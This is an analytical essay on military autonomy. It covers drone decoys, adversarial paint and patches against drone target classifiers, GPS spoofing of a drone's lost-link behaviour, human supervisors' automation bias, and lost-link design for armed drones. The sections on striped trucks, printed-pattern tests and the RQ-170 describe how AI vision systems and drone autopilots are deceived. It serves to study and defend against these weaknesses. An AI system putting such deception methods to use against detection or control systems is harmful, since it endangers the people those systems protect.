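Russia uses decoys mainly to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest, 40 per cent, were decoys. The mix was similar in February 2026, for which the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) counted 5,059 long-range drones, about 63 per cent of them Shaheds. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the cost of a decoy at $2,000 to $3,000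 and that of a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000, so Russia can buy at least 16 decoys for the price of one strike drone.

A defence that could tell decoys from armed drones would save a lot of ammunition, but a rule to ignore anything that looks like a decoy would give Russia a reason to arm some of them. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) says that some decoys already carry reconnaissance equipment, and AP's *Operation False Target* described a Russian plan to hide a new and deadlier weapon among the decoys. Because people run much of Ukraine's air defence, the numbers show how much Russia values decoys, not that automated defences are easier to fool than human crews.

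### Striped trucks

Around the start of June 2026, Russian trucks in occupied Ukraine began to appear in zebra stripes, a revival of the "dazzle" paint used on warships in the First World War. Ukraine was attacking supply roads with drones that use AI to help find targets, including the American-made Hornet. An operator reportedly picks an object that the software may have flagged, and the drone then dives on it. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that the stripes make a truck look different from the images used to train the drone's classifier. He expected any one design to work only briefly. Ukraine could retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and Russia could then change the stripes.

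There is little evidence that the paint works. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Ukrainian drone commander Major Mykola Kolesnyk said it would not stop his unit at all. He had reason to sound confident, but a Russian military channel also doubted that the stripes would affect current algorithms, according to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026). People still fly the drones, as Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) points out, and a person can easily recognize a striped vehicle. The paint might keep the software from flagging a truck, but it would do little against an operator already looking at the road.

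Other cases are also suggestive. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on top of an aircraft's wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to identify the aircraft. Photographs from the year before showed tyres on the wings of Russian aircraft. Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that footage showed Russia's Lancet-3 drones hitting some artillery and rocket launchers but not going after camouflaged targets. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases for a different purpose, to give missiles false targets.

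### Tests of printed patterns

Researchers can design a deceptive pattern more precisely than a soldier painting by hand. They use a computer to find the pattern that, when placed on or near a vehicle, most reduces a particular detector's confidence that a vehicle is there.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested attacks under conditions that favoured the attacker, including full knowledge of the detector, a widely used model called YOLOv3. In computer tests, strips around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 86 per cent on average. When the patterns were printed, a patch on the roof worked better than the strips, still cutting confidence by roughly 66 to 80 per cent. Simulating weather while designing the patterns did not reliably help, and sometimes made them worse.

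*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) used a stricter measure of success. Any large object on a roof may confuse a detector, so the researchers compared their patterns with a control of the same size and counted only the difference. Against the four object detectors they tested, that difference never exceeded 3 percentage points, even in simulation. Models that label an image pixel by pixel were sometimes more vulnerable. The researchers detected no effect when they printed the decals, but the test could rule out only success rates above 13 per cent, and the simulation had predicted 12 per cent.

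The camera's height explains part of the difficulty. Each pixel in the simulation covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal two metres across was only about 36 pixels wide. The design was 256 points wide, so the camera averaged away most of its detail.

A moving target adds changing angles and light. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) used a drone to follow a Jeep around a test site, mostly at 400 feet, and record 22 video sequences. Glare from bright sun distorted the pattern, but it also made the Jeep itself harder for the model to find. Shrestha and colleagues cite this test as evidence that the attack is much harder in practice than earlier work suggested. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) notes that some researchers had dismissed the threat to video detection of vehicles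 altogether because distances and angles keep changing, but that conclusion seems too strong after Woo and Lee's results. Bad weather may also spoil a pattern without helping the weapon, since fog can itself conceal an enemy who only wants to stay hidden.

Few of these tests used military targets. van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, came closer by attacking a detector on recorded footage of military and civilian vehicles one to five kilometres away, but they altered the images digitally instead of putting anything on a vehicle. Like Woo and Lee, they tried to keep vehicles from being detected. Their results don't show how hard it would be to make a friendly vehicle look hostile, which is a different problem.

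### The drone that landed in Iran

In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170, an unarmed stealth drone that the CIA had been flying, apparently almost intact. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an anonymous Iranian engineer described how Iran captured it. By his account, Iranian specialists cut the drone's link to its operators, which made it switch to autopilot and head for home. They then fed it false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran at what it computed to be its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said the drone's underside, which Iran hid behind banners, was damaged because the landing site's altitude differed from the base's by a few metres.

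If this is true, the Iranians only had to predict the drone's lost-link behaviour, meaning what it was programmed to do when it lost contact. They never had to seize the control link.

American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". Experts who spoke to The Christian Science Monitor doubted that Iran could even find a stealth aircraft, let alone imitate encrypted military GPS signals. Most thought the drone had more likely failed and glided to a rough landing, which would also explain the hidden underside. But a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist called the method "certainly possible", and a leaked Air Force report had described ways to spoof encrypted GPS.

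Humphreys and his students tested part of the idea in June 2012. From a hilltop half a mile away, they sent false GPS signals to a civilian drone hovering at 50 feet. The signals made the drone appear to be drifting upwards, so the autopilot lowered it until a safety pilot took over just above the ground. But WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) explains that this drone used civilian GPS, which has no encryption. Humphreys found the Iranian claim not credible, although neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had said how Iran got the drone intact.

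A malfunction looks more likely than the engineer's account, but the public evidence doesn't rule out either. The CIA needed to inspect its other drones for the same defect if a part had failed, or reprogram every RQ-170 if Iran had exploited the lost-link behaviour.

### One weakness in every copy

Common-mode failure is more dangerous when an enemy causes it. Suppose a trick has a one-in-ten chance of fooling any one battery, and an enemy tries it on ten batteries at once. On average it will fool one of them, whether people or computers make the judgement. If ten crews judge independently, the chance that it fools all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if ten copies of the same software receive the same signals, they all produce the same answer, so the chance that it fools all ten is one in ten.

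The enemy can also improve those odds by testing tricks on a captured weapon before the raid, then using one that worked. The Iranian engineer said the method used on the RQ-170 came from studying less advanced American drones that Iran had captured or shot down earlier.

An enemy can sometimes find a weapon's weaknesses without capturing it. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, warn about weapons that use publicly available AI models. A developer can save money by retraining such a model on military images, but this changes only a small part of the network, so weaknesses that an enemy finds in the public version would probably remain. There is real interest in this shortcut. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) examined how well public models could recognise people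 and vehicles in military settings, before and after further training on civilian drone images.

People can be deceived too, and armies built dummy tanks long before image classifiers existed. Human mistakes are also less independent than the calculation assumes. Ten Patriot crews with 2003 training might well have made the same mistake about the Tornado. Still, crews differ in experience and in what else they know about the airspace, and an enemy can't copy a crew and practise on it.

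Designers can give machines some of this variety. Feldman and colleagues recommend building several different models for the same task and rebuilding them regularly. Shrestha and colleagues' results give this some support, because the same pattern affected different models quite differently. Using different sensors should also help. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says that how well the stripes work depends largely on how a drone combines its cameras with thermal sensors, and on whether the paint also hides the truck's heat. But thermal sensors have weaknesses too. The patterns in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) hid 96 per cent of cars from an infrared detector, although only in digital tests.

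The benefit also depends on how the weapon combines its sensors. Suppose it has two sensors of different kinds, and an enemy has a one-in-ten chance of fooling each, independently of the other.

| When the weapon fires | Chance of hiding a real target | Chance of passing off a false target |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports a target, and there is no other | 10% | 10% |
| Both sensors report a target | 19% | 1% |
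| Either sensor reports a target | 1% | 19% |

Requiring agreement would protect friendly aircraft near the air base, but it would also let more enemy missiles through. Under either rule, adding a second sensor can't reduce both risks. A cautious designer might prefer a battery that stops and alerts its crew whenever the sensors disagree. An enemy would then have an 18 per cent chance of fooling exactly one sensor and so stopping the battery.

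### Making the owner switch it off

Any rule that tells a weapon or its crew to stop in certain circumstances gives the enemy a reason to create those circumstances. Suppose the air base's commander orders every battery to cease fire if one of them attacks a friendly aircraft. An enemy who can cause one such attack just before a raid can stop all the batteries from firing without destroying any. Iraq could have gained a great deal in 2003 by provoking the restriction that the Air Force placed on the Patriots, though it did not do so.

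Air forces already use a simpler version of this tactic. They threaten radar crews with anti-radiation missiles, which can lead the crews to switch their radars off. While a radar is off, attacking aircraft are nearly as safe from it as if they had destroyed it.

A false claim of hijacking might be enough to get drones grounded. Harry Raduege, a retired Air Force general, doubted the RQ-170 story partly because a country that could hijack drones would want to keep that secret. But a country that couldn't might gain from pretending it could. If the United States had believed the engineer and grounded its drones, a newspaper article would have ended the flights over Iran. There is no sign that Iran planned this, since the engineer reportedly did not know at first that the Monitor would publish the account. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said that month that the flights would continue.

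Automatic stops are especially vulnerable to exploitation because they are predictable. In May 2010 American share prices fell by nearly 10 per cent within minutes, and US prosecutors later accused a London trader of contributing to the fall by manipulating the market with automated trades. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too quickly. On one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 of them tripped, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. A halt on an exchange applies to everyone trading that share, but a circuit breaker on an air-defence battery would stop only the battery, while the enemy could keep firing missiles.

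There is no well-documented case of an enemy faking a malfunction to get an autonomous weapon withdrawn. The worry is based on the fact that enemies have an incentive to try it and that the tactic resembles older ones. A successful attempt might never be discovered, because it would look like an ordinary fault.

Doing without stop rules would often be worse, since an enemy who had caused one attack on a friendly aircraft could simply cause another. The owner can instead make a provoked shutdown less rewarding. What the enemy can expect to gain is roughly

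gain = chance of triggering the rule × protection lost per hour × hours until the owner restores it.

Holding fire only along the route that friendly aircraft are using gives up much less protection than shutting down every battery. A second type of air defence nearby, with different sensors and software, makes it less likely that one trick will remove all protection. Rehearsing the checks needed to return a battery to service shortens the time it is out of action. An owner could also keep secret the rule for when batteries stop firing, but that will only work until the enemy has watched it operate a few times.

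## Can a human supervisor catch the error in time?

An enemy can learn an automatic stop rule and trigger it on purpose, so an owner might prefer a supervisor who vetoes only the bad shots. To do that, the supervisor needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the machine, the skill to interpret it and the authority to refuse. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had some time and could have held fire, but they lacked outside information and the training to question the computer.

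### How many seconds a person gets

Suppose the radar at the air base detects a missile 25 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile will arrive in about 83 seconds. At 850 metres per second it will arrive in about 29. The crew can't spend all of this time thinking. The radar and computer have to track and classify the missile, and the interceptor then has to reach it while it is still a safe distance from the base. That leaves

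time to decide = (detection distance − interception distance) ÷ missile speed − interceptor's flight time − processing time.

The table uses round numbers for illustration because the real values differ between systems and armed forces keep many of them secret. In this example, the interceptor must hit the missile at least 5 km from the base and needs five seconds to fly that far. The radar and computer need ten seconds.

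| Threat | Speed (metres per second) | Reaches the base after | Comes within 5 km after | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drone | 50 | 500 seconds | 400 seconds | 385 seconds |
| Slower missile | 300 | 83 seconds | 67 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Faster missile | 850 | 29 seconds | 24 seconds | 8.5 seconds |

The last figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If the radar and computer took 20 seconds instead of ten, the crew would have no time to consider the faster missile. To give the crew half a minute, the radar would have to detect it about 43 km away. The crew must also divide the available time among missiles that arrive together, so one person facing four of the faster ones would have about two seconds for each.

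The same crew may face all of these threats. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, newer versions of the system can engage ballistic and cruise missiles, aircraft and loitering munitions (armed drones that can circle while looking for a target). Requiring human approval for every shot would add little risk against a drone that takes more than six minutes to arrive, but could be fatal against the faster missile.

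These figures assume that the battery waits for approval. If the supervisor is on the loop and the battery fires as soon as it has classified the track, the supervisor has no time to act before launch unless the designers have built in a delay. After launch, the supervisor can only abort the interceptor. An interceptor flying at 1,000 metres per second will meet the faster missile about nine seconds after launch and the slower one after about 17.

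A misclassification can also make a decision seem more urgent than it is. The officer near Karbala in 2003 seemed to have very little time because the computer showed a ballistic missile. If it had correctly shown a friendly jet, nobody would have needed to hurry. A rule that gives people more time to consider slower threats would not have helped, because the computer had mistaken the jet for a fast one.

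Commanders can also create time pressure themselves, even when no missile is flying towards them. CIGI's *AI at War* cites an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into Lavender, an Israeli system that flags suspected militants in Gaza. Officers reportedly often approved its targets in under 20 seconds, despite an error rate of 10 per cent. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, think early reports of approvals within seconds are probably incorrect. But it is easy to see why officers would feel pressure to approve targets quickly. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. The same staff would have less than one hundredth of the time to review each target.

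### Watching a machine that is usually right

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of the US Army's air defence branch, asked Army researchers how to keep Patriot crews vigilant. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the research, considers it unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance. Watching for a rare event is tiring, and after long periods without trouble people come to believe that they can skip their checks.

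This is one source of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A more reliable machine can make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a battery misclassifies one track in 1,000 and a supervisor reviews 20 tracks a day. On average, the supervisor will see one mistake every 50 days and confirm about 1,000 correct classifications in between.

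A supervisor who notices a problem still has to work out what is happening. Hawley writes that people who have been monitoring a machine are slower to detect a problem than those who have been controlling it, and then slower to take the right action. He interprets Vane's "one minute of panic" as the crew's scramble to catch up. In the example of the slower missile, a crew that needs 40 seconds to catch up would have 12 seconds left to decide.

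Supervisors also lose skills they rarely use. Hawley compares them with airline pilots who rely too heavily on automated flight controls. Simulators help, but the strange situations in which the crew would most need to intervene are hard to rehearse. Poor design adds to the difficulty. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) quotes a review in which the Navy criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

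Hawley's team reached a similar conclusion about the Patriot. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley explains that designers had automated every function they could and left the crew to monitor the result. The team found automation bias among the crews but traced it to earlier decisions by engineers, trainers and commanders. In his later account, Hawley adds that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with someone at the controls.

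Hawley's view deserves weight because he warned the Army about these problems in a paper he wrote in 1992, 11 years before the two losses. But his evidence doesn't show how often a supervisor will miss an error. He acknowledges that researchers are good at predicting the kinds of mistakes people will make but poor at predicting how many or when.

Automation bias is also hard to separate from obedience in the Patriot cases. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an armed force's procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the organisation is at fault, not the operator's psychology. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system, so we can't tell from their behaviour how much they would have trusted it if left to judge for themselves.

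### What the experiments found

Experiments can separate the two by giving people advice without telling them to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

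Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people who knew somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People who did well in the practice rounds were also less likely to change their answers.

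These figures measure reliance, not error, since they include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. Many participants had good reason to take advice, since on average they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, and guessing would have produced 2.5. A trained crew should do much better. But participants had to answer before they saw the recommendation. A Patriot crew sees the computer's classification from the start and may never form an independent view, so the experiment might underestimate how much a real crew would defer.

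In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets followed incorrect AI advice an estimated 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the public. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training caused the gap, because people who get into West Point may differ from the public in other ways.

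Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials, about the same as the public, and conclude that people underuse AI advice more often than they trust it too much. The figure looks inflated because they seem to have counted everyone who received correct advice and kept their answer, including those whose answer was already right. About half of the cadets' 516 trials should have involved correct advice, so the 229 supposed rejections would be nearly nine in ten of those trials. That rate would be very odd for cadets who had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly.

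Better evidence of distrust comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

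That result eases the fear that soldiers will approve a strike just because a computer recommended it. But a supervisor can trust a machine less than a human colleague and still trust it too much. If people approved 80 per cent of a colleague's bad recommendations and 60 per cent of a machine's, they would still let most of the machine's mistakes through. To know whether supervisors catch errors, we need to know how often they reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones.

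An Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), came closer to measuring this. In it, 81 trainee officers watched videos of a person approaching friendly soldiers and chose whether to shoot or hold fire. Some videos had labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect, even in a second group that saw blurred footage. That group had only 27 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

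The trainees' own perception was a bigger problem. In one set of clips, the person carried either a rifle or an unusually shaped camera. When it was the camera, the modelled chance of a correct decision was only 32 per cent in clear footage and 20 per cent in blurred footage, so most trainees would have shot the person holding it. Trainees were overwhelmingly confident in their decisions even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage. A supervisor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a veto is right.

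These findings may differ from the Patriot cases because of what people could see. The Australian trainees watched the person on video and could ignore the label, while the Patriot crews had little besides symbols that the computer had already interpreted. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a targeting system shows the commander a single "best" target and filters out the alternatives, so even a very sceptical commander can't choose them.

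Adding more people doesn't necessarily fix this. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* describes an experiment in which flight crews received incorrect automated cues. They followed the wrong cues more often than crews who used a paper checklist and talked to each other less before deciding. Two people watching the same display may therefore provide less than twice the protection of one.

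### Why Stanislav Petrov could disbelieve his computer

The best-known case of a person overruling a machine's warning occurred just after midnight on September 26, 1983, when the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Scharre's *Army of None* recounts that the Soviet military had shot down an airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and that the country was on alert for retaliation. More warnings followed, which the computer rated as highly reliable. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided not to report an attack.

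Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than the five missiles on his screen, and that ground radars had not confirmed any of them. A satellite fault could not have affected either piece of evidence. He also had minutes to think, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. His job was to report warnings, not to control a weapon, and the people he reported to would still have had some time to respond if the radars had later detected missiles.

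The crew of the air base battery would have few of these advantages. If they reject a warning about a real missile, others may not have time to correct them. They would also find it much harder to recognise a false alarm. Starting a nuclear war with five missiles is implausible, but in wartime an enemy might well fire a single missile at an air-defence radar.

How sceptical a supervisor should be depends on how common real missiles are. Suppose a computer correctly identifies 99 per cent of missiles and mistakes 1 per cent of harmless objects for missiles. If one object in 1,000 is a missile, only about 9 per cent of the computer's warnings will be real. If half of the objects are missiles, 99 per cent of the warnings will be real. Doubting a warning, as Petrov did, would be sensible in the first case but would get people killed in the second. A crew can't tell which case applies unless someone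 outside the battery tells it what else is flying.

Petrov is also famous because he turned out to be right. Encouraging operators to trust their instincts would produce some people like him, but also some who dismiss real attacks. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* uses his case to argue that humans should be able to override autonomous weapons in unforeseen situations. That seems reasonable, but we can't infer from one success how often overrides would be correct.

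### What could help supervisors

Training has the most direct evidence from real crews. Hawley's team ran a trial with an operational Patriot unit in which expert operators coached crews through repeated, deliberate practice. Armed Forces Journal reports positive results but gives no figures. Units later bought some of the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought was more important. The Army also kept moving people to other jobs before they had the several years they needed to become experts. In 2017 Hawley wrote that mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests whenever events departed from the script.

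The evidence is more mixed for interfaces that explain the machine's reasoning or show its uncertainty. Hood (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when an AI explained its recommendations more fully, but experts were reluctant to use the more sophisticated algorithms. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information made people as willing to approve the AI's strikes as a human officer's. This helps only if the strikes were justified, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong target would make the supervisor less useful. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best designs prompt people to check the output themselves, and that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

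Telling people how reliable the system is may work better than explaining each decision. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. Members of the public changed theirs about as often in either case. A battery could similarly display a warning to its crew that in tests it had often confused descending jets with missiles. The crew could read this in a second or two, which matters when the whole decision takes less than ten seconds. But a fixed warning wouldn't help against an enemy who had found a new way to fool the battery.

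A second sensor would be the most direct way to give the crew independent information. None of these experiments tested one, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning and on accidents like the Tornado's. The battery would also need to display the two sensors' information separately, because the crew can't see a disagreement if the computer combines both into one symbol. For example, the crew could compare a separate infrared image with the radar's classification, if they had time to look at it.

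Designers can also plan points where a person re-enters the decision. Hawley criticises the Patriot's automatic mode for offering few such points, and after 2003 the Army added one called Weapon Safe. Weapon Safe does what commanders had wanted the standby order to do, but operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. Armed Forces Journal describes it as a step back from fully automated operation.

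The air base could use a similar mode on a schedule. The crew might require consent for every shot from ten minutes before friendly aircraft are due until they have landed, and restore automatic fire if a large raid begins. A planned handover would give the crew time to study the airspace before they had to decide, instead of having to take over with 20 seconds left. The crew would still be exposed if the raid arrived at the same time as the aircraft, and an enemy watching the base might well arrange that. No one has published a count of the errors Weapon Safe has prevented or the missiles it would let through.

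Re-entry also requires people who are willing to overrule the machine. In their Lieber Institute article, law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and law student Carolyn Sharp expect operators to become more hesitant as machines become more accurate, because they will doubt their own judgement when it conflicts with the machine's. They want armed forces to encourage justified overrides and to hold people responsible for unjustified ones, judging them by what they knew at the time and not by the result. But the threat of being held responsible could discourage justified overrides too. An operator who vetoes a shot at a real missile will have to explain why, while one who lets the machine fire can say that the computer identified a threat. Unless commanders question both decisions equally hard, agreeing with the machine will be safer for the operator's career.

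## What should a weapon do when it loses contact with its operators?

A supervisor who is willing to overrule a machine still needs a way to reach it. The crew at the air base work close to their battery and could cut its power by hand, but the operator of a drone 50 km away has only a radio link. If an enemy jams that link by overwhelming the drone's receiver with noise, the drone can't receive approvals, vetoes or recall orders. Video travels in the other direction, so the operator might still be able to see an attack but not stop it.

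Jamming prevents a drone with a human in the loop from attacking, because it needs an operator's approval to fire. A drone with a human on the loop can still attack, but its operators can no longer veto the strike. The owner must choose before launch what either drone will do if it loses contact, because nobody can send it new instructions while it is jammed.

### Seven possible responses

Suppose the air base sends an armed drone to destroy the launcher that has been firing missiles at it, and the link fails when the drone is still 20 km away. A hill may be blocking the signal, the antenna may have broken, or the enemy may be jamming it. The drone's software often can't tell which, so its response to a lost link has to suit both accidents and attacks.

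| Lost-link behaviour | Harm if the link failed by accident | Gain to an enemy who cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to the target a human selected | The attack goes ahead even if civilians have since arrived | Very little, unless the enemy can substitute a different target |
| Continue searching for targets | The drone may attack something no person has looked at | Little protection, but a chance to lure the drone to a decoy |
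| Loiter | The drone uses up fuel and stays exposed | Time to move the launcher or shoot down the drone |
| Return | The attack is lost, and friendly air defences may mistake the drone for an enemy | Protection while the jamming lasts, and a clue to where the drone came from |
| Land | The drone may come down on people or where its owner can't recover it | A nearly intact drone with its warhead |
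| Self-neutralise | The owner probably loses the drone | Protection from the attack, and hardware to study |
| Self-destruct | The explosion may hurt people below, and the owner loses the drone | The ability to destroy every such drone that comes within range of a jammer |

Returning to base is a sensible default if most lost links are accidents. But if the enemy jams nine flights in ten, a drone that always returns will complete at most one attack in ten, which gives the enemy a reason to keep jamming. Always returning also makes a drone predictable. If an Iranian engineer's disputed account is true, Iran exploited that predictability to capture an RQ-170 drone.

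If a drone lands when it loses contact, the enemy may capture its data and software along with the drone itself. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, says some Russian drones that attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Ukrainian officials said experts could view the unencrypted terrain images in a drone's computer and examine code showing which targets it had learned to recognise. An enemy can use such information to design better decoys. Encryption would help protect the data and software, and CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukraine encrypting its own drone software.

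Self-destruction protects those secrets better, but self-neutralisation is more flexible because it could disable only the warhead and let the drone fly home unarmed. Landmine law sets standards for both mechanisms, but a mine that fails to destroy itself stays where it was, whereas a drone might not.

An owner can set different behaviours for different stages of the flight. Early on, the drone could loiter for a few minutes in case the link returns and, if it doesn't, disable its warhead and fly home. In the last seconds of a dive at a launcher the operator has just examined, continuing is probably safer, since breaking off could send the drone into something nobody has checked. The hardest case is a drone that has reached the target area but has lost its link before anyone could approve a target, because it has no human-selected target to continue to.

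### How jamming moved targeting on board

Flying home after losing contact was rarely an attractive option for drones in Ukraine, because both sides jam heavily near the front and many drones are cheap one-way weapons that nobody expects to recover. Axe (2026) recounts in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team from late 2024, left disillusioned partly because jamming so often cut the connection between drone and operator.

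A drone can stay under its operator's control by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without a radio signal. But the cable adds weight, leaves less room for explosives and limits flight time, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). The designers of the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone, chose onboard guidance instead. The operator locks on to a target, and if the link then fails, the drone follows the target by camera and completes the attack.

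Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in the Russian V2U drones they recovered in June and July 2025, but no modem or other external communication system in those from October and November. Bondar writes that this makes jamming largely ineffective because there is no signal to jam. It also means Russia can't recall the drone, even when nobody is jamming.

Jamming therefore explains why designers wanted onboard targeting, but it didn't force them to give up the stop command. A drone could keep a receiver for abort orders and still finish an attack if jamming blocked them. The receiver would add cost and new vulnerabilities, as with a data link on the LOCAAS missile. Designers may not think it worth adding to a cheap weapon that its owner expects to lose anyway.

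### Following a chosen target and finding a new one

A person chooses the Molniya's target. The drone's software then follows a moving object that contrasts with its background. It doesn't distinguish a tank from a bus, so avoiding the wrong target depends on the operator who locked it on. If another vehicle crosses in front of the target, such a tracker could switch to it. Still, the operator has seen the target, usually not long before impact. Ukraine's drones in Operation Spiderweb worked in a broadly similar way, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

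Some drone software also searches for targets. Ukraine's defence ministry described one version in June 2026, and the state news agency Ukrinform relayed its explanation in *ШІ проти ворожого тилу*. As the drone approaches a set grid square, the software takes control and analyses the video. If the target is an air-defence position, the software finds the launcher or radar, locks on and steers the dive. The ministry says it can also ignore dummy equipment by examining shape, texture and engine heat.

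Whether this counts as the machine selecting a target depends on what the operator already knew, even if the onboard program is identical. If a reconnaissance drone had found a particular launcher in that square an hour earlier, a person selected the target and the software only has to find it again. If the operator knew only that launchers often hide in the area, the software selects the target.

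Footage often doesn't show whether a drone was guiding itself, either. The maker of Russia's Lancet drone said it hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, a possible sign of autonomous guidance. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told Bondar's team that the flight path looked more like direct human control.

### How widely armies use it, and how often it hits

Terminal guidance has spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year, according to CSIS. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, quoted by Business Insider, judged that neither side was fielding AI drones at scale. Yet Bondar reports about 2,200 launches of one Molniya model in September 2025, and writes that every mass-produced version has basic AI functions by default. Axe writes that terminal guidance spread on a large scale among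 Ukraine's short-range drones in 2025 and among its medium-range drones in 2026.

Figures for total drone production and use don't measure how common autonomous weapons are. Ukraine was making 4.5 million small first-person-view drones a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, but that total includes drones people fly by hand. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, attributed 95 per cent of battlefield strikes to drones, and that figure also includes hand-flown ones. Weapons that select their own targets remain much rarer. *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, a November 2026 AFP report in Gulf News, describes them as not yet in widespread use.

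The best available estimate of hit rates is almost two years old. CSIS reported in early 2025 that autonomous navigation raised a drone's chance of successfully engaging its target from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. At those rates, Ukraine would need five to ten drones for each success without autonomous navigation and fewer than two with it. This is a strong reason to stop relying on a live link. But the researchers interviewed manufacturers as well as military officials, and Ukrainian forces expected the drones to strike only within a "reasonable radius", a loose standard. CSIS also calls the improvement three- to fourfold, but its percentages imply a 3.5- to eightfold increase.

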